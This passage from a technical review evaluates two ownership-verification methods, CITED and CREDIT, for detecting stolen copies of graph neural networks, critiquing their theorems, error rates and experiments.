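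The owner starts with the 10% of nodes on which the model is most uncertain, measured by entropy. Paper A, with class scores of 27% and 73%, has an entropy of 0.58, while a paper with scores of 95% and 5% has 0.20, so A is nearer the boundary. (The published formula also includes the gap between the top two scores, but subtracts them in an order that always makes this term zero.) The owner then ranks the remaining nodes by how close their embeddings and class scores are to those of a boundary node of the same class, and by how many of their neighbours the model puts in other classes, and adds the top 20% to the signature. With these settings, the signature would contain about 760 of Cora's 2,708 papers.

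If the suspect model returns labels, the owner counts how many match those in the signature. If it returns embeddings, the owner measures the Wasserstein distance between the two models' sets of vectors, which is the least movement needed to turn one set into the other. A small distance suggests that the suspect model is a copy.

*CITED* offers a guarantee for labels. With $C$ classes, the probability that the copy gives the target's answer is at least

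$$1 - (C-1)\,e^{-\gamma^2/(8\sigma^2)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the gap between the target's top two raw scores and $\sigma$ reflects how far the copy's weights are from the target's. The proof treats the copy as the target with slightly altered weights. Real thieves train a new model, often with another architecture, and its weights need not resemble the target's at all.

The bound is also weakest on the nodes that the test uses. With seven classes, it is positive only if the gap exceeds $3.8\sigma$, and the signature consists of nodes where the gap tends to be small. The matching theorem for embeddings is wrong as stated, since it gives a copy a higher probability of being within a small distance of the target than within a larger one. Neither theorem limits false accusations, so the paper relies on the assumption that independently trained models have distinctive boundaries.

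The experiments are more persuasive. For each target, the team trained 15 copies and 15 independent models, using five architectures. With embeddings from a GCNII target, the signature separated the two groups perfectly on all seven graphs. With labels, its AUROC ranged from 75.7% on Photo to 99.9% on CiteSeer, while the three watermarks ranged from 16% to 71%. An AUROC of 75.7% means that if you pair a copy with an independent model, the independent model looks more like a copy about one time in four.

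A thief can also alter the copy before using it. The next table shows label-level scores, which are probably also AUROCs, after the team removed 30% of a copy's weights or trained it further on new data.

| Graph | Copy as first trained (%) | 30% of weights removed (%) | Further training (%) | Best watermark, unaltered copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 89.0 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 43.9 |
| CiteSeer | 99.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 58.7 |
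| PubMed | 98.7 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 37.0 |
| Photo | 90.5 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 48.9 |
| Computers | 88.2 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 35.7 |
| CoauthorCS | 97.9 | 56.0 | 66.5 | 46.4 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 98.2 | 67.9 | 64.2 | 62.1 |

*CITED* calls the decline slight, but on the two coauthor graphs the test ended up not much better than guessing.

The simulated attack also favoured the defence. The attacker received full scores and used a fifth of its queries on the nodes with the most ambiguous predictions. The owner builds the signature from such nodes, so the copies probably trained on answers to part of the ownership test. The attack by Podhajski and colleagues instead chooses typical nodes from the middle of each cluster, and nobody has tested *CITED* against it.

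Users seem to lose little accuracy. *CITED* doesn't report the accuracy of undefended models, but one of its baselines, the fingerprint GrOVe, only compares embeddings and leaves the model unchanged, so GrOVe's accuracy can serve as the undefended accuracy. With a GCN, BackdoorWM's models were on average 1.3 points less accurate than GrOVe's over the seven graphs, and *CITED*'s were 1.7 points more accurate.

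The gain comes from training the target for another 50 rounds on the true labels of the signature nodes after the owner has chosen them, which makes the signature less like a pure fingerprint. Because these nodes are drawn from the whole graph, the extra training may give the model labels that the baselines never had, possibly including labels from the test set. It is safer to conclude that the method does no harm than that it improves the service.

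### CREDIT: a test with stated error rates

In *CREDIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to supply a certificate, a threshold with provable limits on how often the test wrongly flags an independent model or misses a copy. (Bolin Shen, who also led *CITED*, is not the Shen of the 2021 attack on inductive GNNs.) The owner adds a little Gaussian noise to every embedding the service returns. To test a suspect, the owner sends both models the same inputs and estimates the mutual information between their embeddings, which measures how much one set of vectors reveals about the other and is zero if they are unrelated.

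The noise limits the mutual information between the service and any other model to

$$\beta = \frac{\Delta^2 n}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two embeddings of neighbouring inputs, $n$ is the number of inputs and $\sigma$ is now the strength of the noise. The test's threshold $\tau$ lies somewhat below $\beta$ and rises with the number of queries that the owner expects a thief to make. A suspect above the threshold counts as a copy. In Shen and colleagues' example, the owner assumes at least 5,000 queries. A certificate for such copies says nothing about a GNN copied with 100.

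The limit $\beta$ applies to copies and innocent models alike, so it cannot separate them. The proof gets the separation by assumption. It takes the mutual information with an independent model to be about zero and the mutual information with a copy to be above $\tau$. What remains is the error from estimating these quantities on a finite set of inputs, and the guarantee is that the test accuses an innocent model with a probability of at most

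$$e^{-2n\tau^2/C^2}, \qquad C = 2(2k+1)\ln n$$

where $n$ is now the number of verification inputs and $k$ is a setting of the estimator.

With the paper's 1,000 inputs and $k = 3$, the lowest value it tries, $C$ is about 97. In one of its tests, the copies had a mutual information of 2.29. Even with the threshold set that high, the guarantee would permit a false accusation rate of 33%. To bring both kinds of error below 5%, with the threshold halfway between zero and 2.29, the owner would need about 22,500 inputs. The paper's two graph datasets, ENZYMES and PROTEINS, contain 600 and 1,113 graphs.

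A bigger difficulty is the assumption that an innocent model shares little information with the target. The most likely innocent suspect is a rival's model trained for the same task, and two good models for one task share a lot of information. If they agree on 90% of inputs spread evenly over ten classes, the mutual information between their embeddings is at least 1.75, because each embedding determines a predicted class. Shen and colleagues measured only 0.04 to 0.05 between their target and an independent model. Either that model was trained for a different task, which their definition of independence permits, or their estimator misses most of the shared information. A rival's true value could be much closer to a copy's than to zero.

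On image classifiers, CREDIT separated copies from independent models perfectly for all four architectures, while the AUROCs of four older methods ranged from 41% to 80%. It also succeeded on a small language model. For graph models, Shen and colleagues report only the accuracy of the defended service, and don't test whether CREDIT can identify copies. Across four GNN architectures, accuracy changed by −1.2 to +1.5 points on PROTEINS and fell by 2.2 to 4.1 points on ENZYMES, where it was only 33% to 51% without the defence. Most of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs.

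Independent evidence on either method is lacking. The benchmark tests neither, and Bolin Shen and Yushun Dong co-wrote all three papers. They also co-wrote the papers on the attack CEGA and the detector ATOM.

### What an owner could do with the proof

An owner with convincing evidence could close the thief's account, ask the company hosting the copy to remove it, or support a legal claim that the customer broke the terms of service. Gathering that evidence requires access to the suspect model. The owner cannot query a copy that the thief uses privately, and CREDIT cannot test a copy that returns only class labels.

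Before accusing anyone, the owner would need to know how often the test wrongly flags independently trained models for the same task. As with alarms about accounts, even a small error rate can make most accusations false when copies are rare. The owner cannot choose a threshold from an AUROC alone, and training a range of independent models to find one takes time and data.

The accused may also claim that the owner invented the secret afterwards, or may plant their own mark and claim to be the original owner. *CITED* addresses this by having the owner publish a commitment in advance, a 64-bit digest of the list of signature nodes. In a dispute, the owner reveals the list so that anyone can check it against the digest. A dishonest owner could prepare two lists with the same 64-bit digest in a few billion attempts, which is easy for a computer, so a longer digest would be better.

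The digest should also cover the target's answers. If it covers only the list of nodes, the owner could later train a model to match a rival's answers on those nodes and present it as the original. The list works as evidence only once, because after the owner reveals it, the thief can retrain the copy to answer those nodes differently.

A watermark that is the same for every customer shows that a model was copied but not who copied it. Proving the copying also does not undo what it revealed. A criminal who has studied a copied fraud detector still knows which payments it lets through, and that knowledge stays useful until the owner changes the detector.
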